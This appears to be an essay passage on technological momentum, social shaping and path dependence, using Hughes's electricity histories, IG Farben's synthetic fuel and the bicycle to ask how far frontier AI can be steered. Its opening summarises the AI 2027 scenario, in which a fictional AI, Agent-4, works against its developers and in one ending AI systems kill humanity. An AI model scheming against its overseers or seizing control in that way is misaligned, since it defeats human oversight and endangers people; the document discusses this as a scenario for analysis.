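# Technological momentum, social shaping and path dependence: how technologies are steered, and what this implies for frontier AI

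## What it means to steer a technology

Scholars of technological change study why a technology takes the form it does, and how far people can alter its course once it has begun to spread. Historians, sociologists and economists each developed an answer in the 1980s. None of these answers rests on a few decisions by powerful people, whereas some of the most widely read writing on artificial intelligence (AI) does. A fictional vote and a real electricity supply illustrate the difference.

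In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by Rodriguez and Cox. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which by September 2027 has Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo about this to the press. The White House then sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

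The scenario *AI 2027* has two endings, which diverge when a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and AI systems kill off humanity in 2030. In the other, two members switch sides, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and humans stay in control.

London's electricity supply in the early twentieth century took shape without a comparable vote. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations, 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies, according to the historian Thomas P. Hughes in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991). A Londoner might use different kinds of electricity at home and at the office. Chicago by then had a single system, with a few large power stations and low costs. British engineers were no worse than American ones and could buy the same equipment. Hughes traces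 the difference to a series of Acts of Parliament from 1882 onwards, which kept electricity supply within the old boundaries of parishes, vestries and counties so that local governments could regulate the companies or buy them. These Acts mattered a good deal, but no member of Parliament chose to have 49 types of supply system. Those systems resulted from decades of separate investments that companies and local authorities made under the Acts.

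Railway gauges, the widths between the rails, also spread piecemeal. A company that wants its trains to run onto a neighbour's line has a reason to copy the neighbour's gauge, and so does the next company along.

### Steering and decisive choices

Steering a technology means deliberately making a lasting change to its design, pace or uses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of AI risk scenarios, borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people then decide whether to walk through. People therefore act at two points, invention and adoption, and those who want to adopt a technology may hire others to invent it. A government can steer invention by funding one line of research, and a hospital can steer adoption by declining to buy the resulting product, though one hospital alone will have little effect.

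The term "decisive choice" is narrower and means a decision by one person or a small group without which the technology would have taken a lastingly different course. Many decisions by powerful people fail this test. Robert Fulton, who had introduced steamboats on the Hudson River, obtained a monopoly on steamboat traffic on the Mississippi. His partners built boats there much like the eastern ones, which were long, narrow and deep in the water, but the Mississippi was shallow, muddy and full of sandbars. Hughes recounts that by 1818, broad shallow vessels with lighter high-pressure engines had displaced Fulton's design despite his legal monopoly.

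The test also requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, which is usually the harder part. Scientists and engineers on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, disagreed about how to cool the reactors that made plutonium. DuPont's engineers leaned towards gas, while the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner recommended liquid bismuth and water respectively. A fairly small group of people settled on water. Whether their choice was decisive depends on whether reactor builders would have come round to water anyway, which can't be determined from this episode alone.

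The vote in *AI 2027* passes the test because the scenario was written that way. The ending in which the race continues was written first, as the one that seemed most plausible. The other ending starts from the same branching point and follows the course of events that seemed most likely to leave humans in control, though *AI 2027* warns that it does not recommend everything on that branch. Even in this ending, the committee needs a lot of help. It votes to slow down partly because its members are afraid and partly because the leaked memo has set off immense public pressure. OpenBrain then cuts the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and eventually shuts Agent-4 down. The replacement, Safer-1, is easier to monitor but much weaker. It speeds up AI research about 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

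That puts OpenBrain's lead at risk, so the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, to close the most advanced projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. According to a side note in *AI 2027*, this works because the heads of those companies cooperate, bringing no lawsuits and accepting token payments. If they had gone to court, the 6–4 vote might have achieved little. The vote is decisive only because many people who took no part in it go along with the result, and the story has to give them reasons to.

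Kokotajlo's team has since published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about what they think should happen. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway growth in AI capability. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 after what Rodriguez and Cox describe as a cautious decade of safety work. The agreement between the two governments is again the main means of steering, although verifying it over so many years would require far more than signing it.

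### Technological determinism

Technological determinism combines two claims, that technology develops by its own logic and that it causes social change, and a person can hold one without the other. Jedlička distinguishes a strong form, in which technology follows its own logic and determines what happens to society, from a weaker form, in which society also influences technology but technology has the greater influence. If the strong form is right, people cannot steer technology, whereas the weaker form allows them to steer it against resistance.

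Hughes retells a good example of determinist reasoning from Lynn White's *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). Peasants who moved from the Mediterranean into the river valleys of northern Europe met heavy, wet soil and adopted a heavy wheeled plough to work it. The plough needed eight oxen. Few peasants owned eight, so they pooled their animals, combined their land into large open fields and planned the work together under a village council. This arrangement gave rise to the manor, one of the central institutions of the Middle Ages. White knew of many exceptions and regarded the sequence only as typical. Each step is plausible, and the reasoning is determinist because it explains a form of society by a tool.

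Determinists have difficulty explaining why the same devices have led to very different results. London and Chicago drew on the same electrical science but ended up with different systems of supply. If dynamos and transformers had dictated the outcome, the two systems should have been much alike. Cases like this weigh heavily against the strong form of determinism as a general theory, but they are consistent with technology having social effects, as electricity clearly did.

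Determinism also has a better defence than its critics tend to allow. States and firms compete, and those that turn down a more powerful technology lose ground to those that adopt it, so after a few generations the survivors look much alike. This can happen without machines having a will of their own. On this argument, a historian who compares continents over five centuries will find far fewer choices that mattered than one who follows a single workshop for five years. Executives in *AI 2027* make the same argument on a smaller scale when they point to DeepCent's two-month lag as evidence that somebody else will continue if OpenBrain stops.

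Jedlička argues that determinist habits persist in writing about AI. He examines two accounts from 2025, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose control of their societies through a gradual accumulation of harms and dependencies rather than a single takeover. He objects that these accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. Hardly anyone in them organises, resists or changes their mind, although people have done all of this in response to earlier technologies. Jedlička grants that determinist thinking is useful for identifying physical limits, such as the energy that AI systems require. He seems right about what the scenarios omit, but this is a weaker reason to think their outcomes unlikely, because people could resist and still fail to prevent them.

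### Three accounts of how technologies take their course

Hughes dates historians' break with determinism to about 1980. Before that, he writes, they mostly produced detailed narratives of machines. His main example is *A History of Technology*, five volumes that Oxford University Press published in the 1950s, which describe how better generators replaced earlier ones and discuss society in a closing essay, as the recipient of the results. Hughes was a leading figure in the movement that replaced this kind of history, so his date deserves some caution. In the same essay, he calls Alfred Chandler, whose 1977 history of American management won a Pulitzer Prize, a technological determinist. So determinism may have lost influence among specialists while still appearing in published histories.

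Hughes, a historian, took the large technical system as his unit of analysis, meaning a network of devices, firms, laws, skills and finance that works as a whole. He wanted to explain why electricity supply grew so differently in different places when the basic equipment was available to all of them. In *Networks of Power* (1983), which *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) quotes, he proposed that historians could study all large-scale technology as a history of systems. He used the term "technological momentum" for the resistance to redirection that such a system gains as assets, skills and interests build up around it.

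Sociologists began by studying individual artefacts. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) observed that their colleagues had studied scientific knowledge and technological innovation almost entirely separately, and proposed studying them together. Sociologists of science were already asking how a community comes to accept a claim as fact. Pinch and Bijker asked how one bicycle design came to be accepted as the proper one when sports cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men all wanted different things from a bicycle. They called each set of people who shared a view of the bicycle a "relevant social group".

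The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur did the best-known early work on path dependence. They studied how users and firms choose, one after another, between rival technologies, and asked why a market might settle on one for reasons other than its merits. Arthur's answer, as *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) summarises it, is that positive feedback can stabilise a path once people have taken it, even if the alternatives are not fundamentally inferior. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, distinguishes path dependence, in which past decisions make some later choices more costly than others, from the stricter case of lock-in, in which they make the alternatives effectively unavailable.

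The historians and the sociologists met in July 1984 at a workshop on the social study of technology at the University of Twente in the Netherlands (STS Infrastructures, *International Workshop on New Developments in the Social Studies of Technology (1984)*). Bijker, Hughes and Pinch (1987) edited the papers into a book, *The Social Construction of Technological Systems*. Its title combines the sociologists' approach, social construction, with the historians' unit of study, the technological system. The book's thirteen essays (reissued in Bijker, Hughes and Pinch, 2012) cover technologies from thirteenth-century galleys to twentieth-century missiles. Donald MacKenzie's essay on missiles shows why the two fields could learn from each other. Groups with different military aims influenced how accurate guidance systems became, and that accuracy then influenced their aims.

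The economists worked separately in the same years. They asked different questions and used mostly different methods, building formal models of adoption where the Twente group wrote case histories. All three accounts still describe a period when a technology could develop in several ways and a later one when it becomes difficult to change, but they give different causes for the shift.

### How companies build frontier AI

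Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights step by step to improve its predictions. Further training rewards useful answers and completed tasks. The arithmetic in each step is simple, but there is so much of it that developers spread it across many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for customers also takes chips.

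A small number of companies do this work. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Jedlička writes that seven very large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, backed by banks, venture capital, research organisations and government agencies. His list includes both firms that build frontier models and firms that mainly supply them, such as the chip designer Nvidia, which fairly reflects how closely the two depend on each other. He adds that the Chinese state is investing vast resources in AI research, partly for military ends.

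AI developers depend first on chip suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use for training, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. The chips must be housed and cooled in data centres, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city, so developers also need power stations, grid connections and the consent of whoever controls them. Developers have to pay for all of this well before a model brings in revenue. They have therefore relied on outside capital, and Jedlička notes that OpenAI's early funders included technology companies and entrepreneurs who had profited from the internet boom.

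Assets of this kind are expensive and last a long time, and *Expert Assessment* argues that building them creates considerable inertia. It applies the same argument to model design, because the prevailing approach influences industry standards, what universities teach and which research gets priority. The committee in *AI 2027* votes on whether one company may keep using one model. Other people own most of what that company runs on, and they have their own reasons to keep supplying it and sometimes the power to stop.

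## Technological momentum in large systems

Thomas Hughes studied why a technology becomes harder to redirect once suppliers, staff and lenders depend on it. He introduced the term "technological momentum" in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry, developed it in *Networks of Power* (1983) and revised it in essays of 1987 and 1994. Shields (2007) traces these changes in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*. In 1969 Hughes wrote of a technology gathering force by itself. From 1983 he attributed momentum to a whole system, and in 1987 he insisted that even large, long-established systems do not become autonomous.

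Hughes's systems include people and organisations as well as equipment. In *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of his book *American Genesis* (1989), he says this mixture makes such systems hard to understand, whereas a car or an aeroplane on its own is not.

### From invention to consolidation

In his 1987 essay, Hughes divides the life of a system into invention, development, innovation, transfer, growth, competition and consolidation. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018) point out in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* that these phases overlap and do not always come in that order. The main obstacle to the system changes from phase to phase, and so does the kind of person who can remove it, whom Hughes calls the system builder.

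During invention and development, the system builder is an inventor who also starts businesses. Hughes's standard example is Thomas Edison. In an American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes said that Edison invented a whole lighting system, not just a bulb. Such inventors often need a new company as well as a new device. Elmer Sperry, an American inventor of navigation and control equipment, seldom found a manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had already invested skill and capital, so he founded several companies to make and sell his inventions.

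Innovation brings an invention into commercial use, and transfer takes it to another region or country, where it usually needs redesigning. Hughes describes American engineers who insisted on using their own insulation for power lines in India. The Indians warned them that local insects would destroy it, and it failed as they had predicted.

As the system grows and competes with others, managers take over as system builders. In electricity, much of their work was raising the load factor, which is average demand as a share of peak demand. A utility must own enough plant for its busiest hour, and that plant earns nothing while it stands idle. Suppose a factory needs 1,000 kilowatts by day and a street of houses needs 1,000 kilowatts in the evening. Two utilities serving them separately would need 2,000 kilowatts of plant in total, whereas one utility serving both would need 1,000 and would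 keep it running for twice as long. A manager therefore has reason to sign up customers who use power at different times, over as wide an area as possible.

By the time a system consolidates, the difficult problems are financial and legal, and the system builders are mostly financiers and consulting engineers. In *Managing Change*, Hughes describes two consulting engineers who worked on regional power systems between 1910 and 1930. They knew and cared a great deal about the technology, and treated finance, new institutions and political power as means of bringing it into use. He thought business entrepreneurs usually had the opposite priorities.

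### Reverse salients

A reverse salient is a component that lags behind the rest of a system and holds back its growth. Hughes took the phrase from a college lecture on the First World War battle of Verdun, where it described a deep German bulge into an otherwise even French line that the French had to concentrate on correcting. He preferred it to "bottleneck", which he found too simple for a front that advances in some places and falls back in others.

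Hughes's best worked example is the gyrocompass, which he traces to changes in ships, whereas earlier writers had treated it as one more of Sperry's many inventions. From the mid-nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors and lights. The iron and the motors produced magnetic fields that pulled the compass needle away from north. Better guns and gunpowder also let ships fire over longer distances, at which a small compass error caused a large miss. An arms race provided the research money. By the eve of the First World War, several inventors, including Sperry, had introduced the gyrocompass, which finds its direction from the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetic fields.

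Shipbuilders unintentionally created a fault in the compass by improving other components, and the fault then attracted inventors and funds. That also makes it doubtful that any one inventor was indispensable. Transmission lines, for example, lost power between the wires as engineers raised the voltage. According to Shields, three engineers working independently at Westinghouse, General Electric and Cornell University solved that problem.

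Correcting a reverse salient adds to a system's momentum because the system can then go on growing. Hughes calls inventions that make such corrections "conservative". If nobody can correct the fault within the existing system, a "radical" invention may solve it by starting a competing system. What counts as a reverse salient is not always clear, however. Shields shows that Hughes sometimes meant a single technical problem and sometimes a larger difficulty made up of several. Hughes writes in his 1987 essay that nuclear power brought reverse salients that were hard to correct, but he does not specify them. In the American Heritage interview he names one, the disposal of radioactive waste. The term is most useful when an engineer of the time would have recognised the lagging component, as naval engineers did with the compass.

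### What momentum consists of

In physics, momentum is mass multiplied by velocity. Hughes compared a system's machines and structures to mass, its rate of growth to velocity and its goals to direction. He gave no units for these, so a system's momentum cannot be calculated. His explanation rests on the assets and people he lists, which resist change for different reasons.

Durable assets slow the switch to new technology because their owners have already paid for them. Suppose that, per unit of electricity, an old type of power station costs 3 pence to run and 2 pence to build, while a new type costs 2 pence to run and 2 pence to build. A newcomer would choose the new type, because it costs 4 pence in total rather than 5. Someone who already owns an old station compares only its 3 pence running cost with the 4 pence for a new one, and so keeps it until it wears out or its running costs rise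 above 4 pence.

Trained staff have a similar reason to resist. An engineer with fifteen years' experience of one kind of plant is worth less elsewhere, and managers who built their careers running such plants will probably judge new proposals by what they know. Hughes told American Heritage about a friend, a major inventor, whose corporate employer encouraged him to leave and paid for him to set up his own workshop because it wanted to free him from its bureaucracy.

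Outside organisations add to a system's momentum. Suppliers build machines that fit only this system, universities teach its methods, and regulators write rules for the existing design. Lenders depend on the system for repayment. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* describes investors and banks as having embedded their fortunes in its physical equipment. People who want to change one part therefore have to deal with all the others. Hughes warned that if reformers altered only the technical components, these might "snap back into their earlier shape".

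Growing systems also take over parts of their surroundings. The essay *Momentum* gives the example of large companies that buy smaller suppliers and try to control their workers' unions. Each step protects the system against accidents and opponents, and leaves fewer outsiders who can pressure it.

### Why momentum depends on time

In a 1994 essay for a volume on technological determinism, Hughes argued that the relation between technology and society depends on the age of the system. A young system has few assets and unsettled goals, and its builders need money and permission from people who can easily refuse, so society mostly shapes the system. Customers, employees and governments have arranged their affairs around a mature system, so it shapes them more than they shape it. Hughes concluded that social explanations work best for young systems and determinist explanations work best for systems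 with high momentum.

He illustrated this with EBASCO, an electric utility holding company of the 1920s. In Shields's summary, society shaped the company more at first, but the company came to shape society as it gained momentum, until the Great Depression broke its power. The shift is a matter of degree, since public and political pressure forced the American car industry to improve fuel economy and reduce pollution even after it had matured. Age matters only because assets, skills and interests usually build up over time, so a system that stayed small for fifty years would gain little momentum from its age.

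*Momentum* concludes that a society should choose carefully before a system grows. French carmakers began over a century ago with small numbers of luxury vehicles and racing cars, and by the time of the essay about a fifth of the French economy was tied to cars. But people choosing early know least about what will follow, and *Momentum* acknowledges that governments often could not foresee the effects of private decisions. It argues that developing countries such as China can learn from mistakes made elsewhere. This is sensible advice for latecomers, but whoever builds a system first has no such examples.

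### Electricity in Chicago and London

Hughes's clearest evidence that politics can shape a young technology is the contrast between Chicago, which had a single electricity system, and London, which had 65 utilities with 10 frequencies and 49 types of supply. London's utilities used 32 voltage levels for transmission and 24 for distribution, and the city's generating stations had an average capacity of little more than 5,000 kilowatts. Because their networks were so numerous, small and incompatible, the utilities could not pool their customers' demand, so the load factor was low and the price high. Londoners used little electricity by the standards of American and German cities. Chicago's utility, by contrast, could keep its large turbine-driven stations busy for more of the day.

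British engineers were as capable as American ones, and observers recognised London's small stations as very well designed. Hughes therefore looks for the cause in politics, as the engineers did at the time. Their professional body, the Institution of Electrical Engineers, objected to "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin" and wanted economic considerations alone to set the limits of supply areas.

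The British legislation that began in 1882 kept to local government boundaries so that local governments could regulate the companies or buy them. If the generating station stood in one district and the transformers in another, neither authority would have effective control. Hughes told American Heritage that the British rejected large interregional systems to protect their local governments, which they valued highly, and he did not regard this as stupidity. London's industrial development suffered as a result, while Chicago's output rose quickly, according to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*.

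Berlin had a few large stations in the centre. In *Networks of Power*, Hughes titled his chapter on Berlin "The Coordination of Technology and Politics", the one on Chicago "The Dominance of Technology", and the one on London "The Primacy of Politics". The Berlin case suggests that political involvement did not have to produce fragmentation, and that the form of the British laws mattered more than the fact that Parliament legislated. The three cities also differed in size and industry, among other things, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap was due to the laws.

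London's electricity supply stayed fragmented until nationalisation of the whole industry merged the suppliers in 1948, 66 years after the legislation began. *Constituents of the London Electricity Board* (2023) records that when the board began work on 1 April, it took over distribution from 30 local authorities and 11 companies. The largest company area covered about 52 square miles, while the borough of Shoreditch supplied only 658 acres, about one square mile. A fragmented system can apparently gain momentum much as a unified one does, because each small supplier has its own cables, staff and local politicians to protect.

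### Gasoline from coal

Hughes's 1969 article examines why the chemical company IG Farben agreed to make fuel for Hitler's government. During the First World War, BASF, a German firm that later became part of IG Farben, made ammonia by the Haber-Bosch process, which combines hydrogen with nitrogen at high pressure. This work left BASF with engineers and chemists skilled in high-pressure chemistry, expensive plant, and technically trained managers who regarded the field as their own. In Hughes's account, they had a drive to produce and create, but too little to do after the war.

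Making gasoline from coal suited them well. In coal hydrogenation, chemists add hydrogen to coal under high pressure to make liquid fuel. Germany had plenty of coal but no domestic source of crude oil, and motor traffic was growing. IG Farben built a gasoline plant at Leuna in 1926. The plant was producing 70,000 tons a year by late 1929, which disappointed the company's executives, and 100,000 by 1931. The Depression then ruined the market for the fuel.

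IG Farben now had a large plant, a skilled staff and too few buyers. In December 1933, less than a year after Hitler became chancellor, it signed a contract to supply the German state with synthetic gasoline. Hughes argues that the company wanted to keep Leuna running. The technology, he wrote, "hung heavily upon the corporation that developed it" and contributed to the decision to cooperate with the Nazis. The Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* says that coal hydrogenation works later kept Germany fighting in the Second World War.

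Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, emphasizes Germany's need for fuel. He argues that liquid fuels were cleaner, more convenient and richer in energy than coal, and that German scientists and engineers wanted to ensure that the country would never be without them. He dates the history of coal hydrogenation from 1910, before BASF had any wartime plant to keep in use. His account explains well why Germans developed the process and why a government preparing for war would pay for it, but Hughes's better explains why this company was so willing to sell in 1933, when the commercial market had collapsed.

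Prosecutors at Nuremberg later based a conspiracy charge against IG Farben officials on the 1933 contract, but the tribunal did not uphold the charge. Hughes said he was not trying to refute it and allowed that some officials may have collaborated. Shields nevertheless reads the article's conclusion as depicting a company pushed forward by some autonomous power. That image goes further than the evidence, because the executives could have closed Leuna and accepted the loss. Their investment made closure expensive, and they chose to sign the contract instead.

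Hughes (1994) gives a shorter example of an asset that needed a new use, the dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama. The federal government began it during the First World War to power the manufacture of nitrates for explosives, although Shields credits it to the Tennessee Valley Authority in the 1930s. The war ended before the dam was finished. Hughes compares the remaining structure to a magnetic field that attracted plans suited to its characteristics. Such a dam can serve many purposes, but most of them involve generating electricity.

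### How momentum ends

Hughes never regarded momentum as irresistible. In *American Genesis* he suggests that gasoline shortages changed the design of cars, that the Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear power and that the *Challenger* explosion sidetracked the manned space programme. Sovacool and colleagues think his phases stop too early, and add three that a mature system may go through: reconfiguration, contestation and decline.

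In reconfiguration, the operators adapt and mostly keep control. When steamships replaced sailing ships in Britain, for example, the main ocean freight companies adopted them and remained in charge. Operators may also use their position to choose among customers. After British electricity, gas and telephone networks had expanded, their owners could concentrate on profitable business users and gradually withdraw from poor or rural areas.

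Contestation begins when others challenge the operators' control. In South Africa, the state electricity company Eskom had a near-monopoly until independent producers began to challenge it in 2008. A government programme launched in 2011 awarded 77 independent projects contracts for more than 5,000 megawatts of capacity. Bid prices for solar and onshore wind power fell by more than half in three years. Eskom responded by delaying the agreements to buy the projects' power. When Sovacool and colleagues wrote in 2018, it was still uncertain whether Eskom would adapt or stagnate.

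A crisis can lead people to contest a system much faster. On 17 October 2000 a broken rail caused a fatal train crash at Hatfield in England. The network's managers imposed emergency speed limits at 81 sites that day. By the end of November, inspectors had found cracks at 3,400 sites, and 850 sites had speed limits. The crash led to a financial and institutional restructuring that changed who ran the industry and how, but Britain went on running trains over the same network.

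Decline usually takes much longer. Rail's share of French land freight fell from more than 70 per cent in the 1920s to less than 40 per cent by the 1970s, as road transport grew. In Britain, coal was already in decline when the London smog of 1952 killed thousands of people. Parliament passed Clean Air Acts, households turned to gas for heating, and cheap imported oil became available. Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, was hostile to the coal industry, and privatised electricity companies switched to gas in the 1990s. Coal production fell from 44 million tons in 1995 to 9 million in 2015. Several governments took decisions that hastened this decline, but each time earlier events had already weakened the industry.

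### Measuring momentum beforehand

Once the outcome is known, a historian can always say that a system survived because it had momentum, or collapsed because outside forces were stronger. Used this way, the concept restates the outcome without explaining it. Shields notes that critics have questioned the concept's explanatory power, and proposes a "momentum profile" that an analyst could draw up at a given moment. The profile would describe how much momentum a system has compared with similar systems and with its own past, what goals that momentum serves, and what forces are strengthening or weakening it.

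His trial profile of American air travel rates its momentum as large but fairly constant. Strong passenger demand and more efficient aircraft support it, while fuel, health care and security costs work against it. The profile is a useful checklist, but it contains no figures, and another analyst could easily reach a different rating. Many of Hughes's components can be assessed more rigorously, both for power stations and for newer assets such as AI data centres.

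| Component | What an analyst could measure beforehand | What the figures would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Durable assets | Cost not yet recovered, remaining working life, value in another use | New uses that nobody has thought of |
| Trained staff | Number with specialised skills, pay they would lose elsewhere | Pride in the work and loyalty to it |
| Suppliers | Share of their sales that depends on the system | How quickly they could retool |
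| Lenders | Outstanding debt and repayment dates | Whether a government would rescue them |
| Regulators | Laws, licences and standards written for the existing design | How quickly politicians could change them |

An analyst in 1931 could have used such figures to predict that IG Farben would probably look for a buyer who would guarantee sales, since the company had an expensive plant with rising output, specialised staff and a collapsing market. The figures could not have shown that Hitler would be in power two years later, or that he would want the fuel for rearmament.

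American streetcars are a harder test of the idea of technological momentum. By the First World War, few towns of more than 10,000 people lacked a streetcar system, and judged by its tracks, vehicles and staff, the industry had a great deal of momentum in 1914. Over the next two years, drivers of jitneys, which were cheap unlicensed taxis, took as many as half the passengers of some streetcar companies. The companies used the law to put most jitneys out of business, but passengers went on to buy cars and the streetcars declined anyway. The companies' investment in tracks did not bind their passengers, who could switch to a jitney for the price of a ride. An analyst can therefore use figures on assets and debts to judge how hard a system's owners will fight to keep it, but whether they succeed also depends on their customers' switching costs, meaning what customers must give up or pay to change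 to something else.

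## How social groups and users shape technology

The passengers who abandoned American streetcars changed urban transport by switching products. People can also change the product itself, by persuading makers to redesign it or by using it for something the makers never intended. Pinch and Bijker set out a method for studying this process, known as the social construction of technology, and applied it to the bicycle.

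### The method, step by step

An analyst first identifies the relevant social groups by looking for people who talk about the artefact in the same way, as *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* explains. A group can be an army, a company or a loose collection of individuals, and its members may oppose the artefact rather than buy it. If they attach different meanings to the artefact, the analyst splits the group. Pinch and Bijker treat women cyclists separately because custom kept women off the bicycles that young men rode, but they doubt that a study of fluorescent lamps would benefit from treating women users separately.

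The analyst then lists the problems that each group has with the artefact. A feature counts as a problem only if some group regards it as one. For each problem, the analyst collects the rival solutions, including those that failed. Solutions need not be technical. If a woman in a skirt cannot ride a high bicycle, a designer can lower the bicycle, or other people can stop objecting to women in trousers. Pinch and Bijker say that an artefact has interpretive flexibility while different groups understand it differently and its design is still open.

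Closure occurs when the groups stop disputing the design and take one form for granted. To reach closure, a group only has to regard its problem as solved. Sellers may persuade people that the problem has gone, which Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure. A group may also accept an artefact because it solves a different problem from the one its inventor had in mind.

### The bicycle

Riders of the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, known as the Ordinary or "penny-farthing", pedalled a very large front wheel directly. A bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn of the pedals, but it also raised the seat, and riders sometimes pitched over the handlebars. People disagreed about whether this danger was a fault.

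| Group | What the high-wheeler meant to them | What they wanted or did |
|---|---|---|
| Young men with money and nerve | A machine for sport | Larger front wheels, for speed |
| Women | Unsafe, and improper to ride | Rode tricycles, and later low bicycles adapted for them |
| Older men who wanted transport | Unsafe | A steadier machine |
| Anti-cyclists | An object of ridicule and hostility | Jeered, threw stones, pushed sticks into the wheels |

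In 1885 a magazine told a young woman that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church on Sunday. Makers nevertheless began to see women as customers, and by 1890 the annual Stanley Exhibition of Cycles included many low bicycles adapted for them.

Designers tried several answers to the safety problem at once. The Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885) were safer versions of the high-wheeler. Lawson's Bicyclette had a lower front wheel and a chain that drove the rear one. The Bicyclette failed commercially, while companies produced and sold some of the others. A historian working backwards from the modern bicycle would still make the Bicyclette its ancestor and treat the others as curiosities. Pinch and Bijker therefore date the invention of the safety bicycle to the 19 years from 1879 to 1898. By 1898,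 the term meant a bicycle with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

The makers of the Facile bicycle attempted rhetorical closure, which means persuading people that a problem is solved without necessarily solving it. They advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that the bicycle's height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. Buyers cannot all have believed the advertisements, since low-wheeled bicycles eventually won.

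The air tyre reached closure differently. Small wheels shook their riders badly, and Dunlop and his supporters offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration. Other makers put springs in the frame, saddle or steering bar, and some still sold spring frames in 1896. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not think vibration was a problem. The public found the "sausage tyre" hilarious, and most engineers disliked it. One reviewer worried that it would lose air and slip on muddy roads, and predicted that its ugliness alone would keep it out of general use.

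Then a racer rode on air tyres. Spectators laughed when the bicycle came onto the track, but stopped when it beat every rival. Handicappers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable start, and before long every serious racer used air tyres. Sporting cyclists and the public had accepted the tyre as a way to go faster, whatever they thought about vibration. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem. They do not explain how the engineers came to accept the tyre. This is a gap in the account, because the engineers had the most specific objections and a race would not have shown them how the tyre behaved on mud.

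### The symmetry rule

Pinch and Bijker do not accept "it worked better" as an explanation of why the air tyre won. They follow David Bloor's rule for the sociology of science, which is to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Physicists once believed in N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist. A historian who attributes that belief to wishful thinking, but attributes belief in X-rays to the fact that they are real, has not explained how anyone became convinced of X-rays.

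Applied to technology, the rule means that historians have to explain why a technology "worked better", including for whom, at what and by whose test. The air tyre was better for racing and possibly worse in mud. Racing mattered so much because sporting cyclists and spectators accepted it as the proper test. They might have objected that performance on a track reveals little about what ordinary cyclists need on a road.

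This is good advice for historians, but physical performance still matters. The spectators expected the tyre to fail, and the result astonished them. Their love of speed explains why the result mattered, but it did not make the bicycle fast. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes strong from mild social constructivism. Roughly, the mild version allows an artefact's physical properties to have effects of their own, while the strong version treats even its working as a product of social interpretation. The race fits the mild version much better.

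### Social shaping and missile accuracy

Other researchers gave more attention to employers, armies and states. Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman collected many of their studies in *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985). Robin Williams and David Edge, who surveyed the field in 1996, stressed that people make choices throughout a technology's development, often without noticing, about both the details of a device and the direction of research. The historian David Noble, who according to Shields saw technological development as mainly social, studied automatic machine tools. He argued that American managers preferred tools that ran on programmers' instructions to ones that copied a skilled machinist's movements, partly to take control of the work away from the machinists.

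In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie asked who wanted American nuclear missiles to become far more accurate between the 1950s and the 1980s, a change that can look like plain technical progress. A missile aimed at a city can miss by a kilometre and still destroy much of it, but one aimed at a buried missile silo must land very close. The US Navy at first wanted submarine missiles that could threaten cities in retaliation, which required only modest accuracy. Many in the Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet weapons, which required much more. Charles Stark Draper, who ran a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, promoted guidance instruments that tracked a missile's movements without outside signals, and found military customers for ever more precise versions.

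Better instruments then changed what the military wanted. Strategists could plan attacks on silos that earlier missiles would have missed, which gave the services a reason to order still better instruments. By the 1980s even the Navy was developing a missile, Trident II, that could attack hardened targets.

Experts also disputed how accurate the missiles were. *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (Kline and Pinch, 1996) cites MacKenzie's work among studies of how groups contest test results. American crews fired test missiles from California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, but in a war they would have fired them north over the Arctic. Critics doubted that the Pacific results would hold for the Arctic route. The objection was similar to the one about race tracks and roads, except that nobody could test the missiles on the real route.

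### Expectations that help to fulfil themselves

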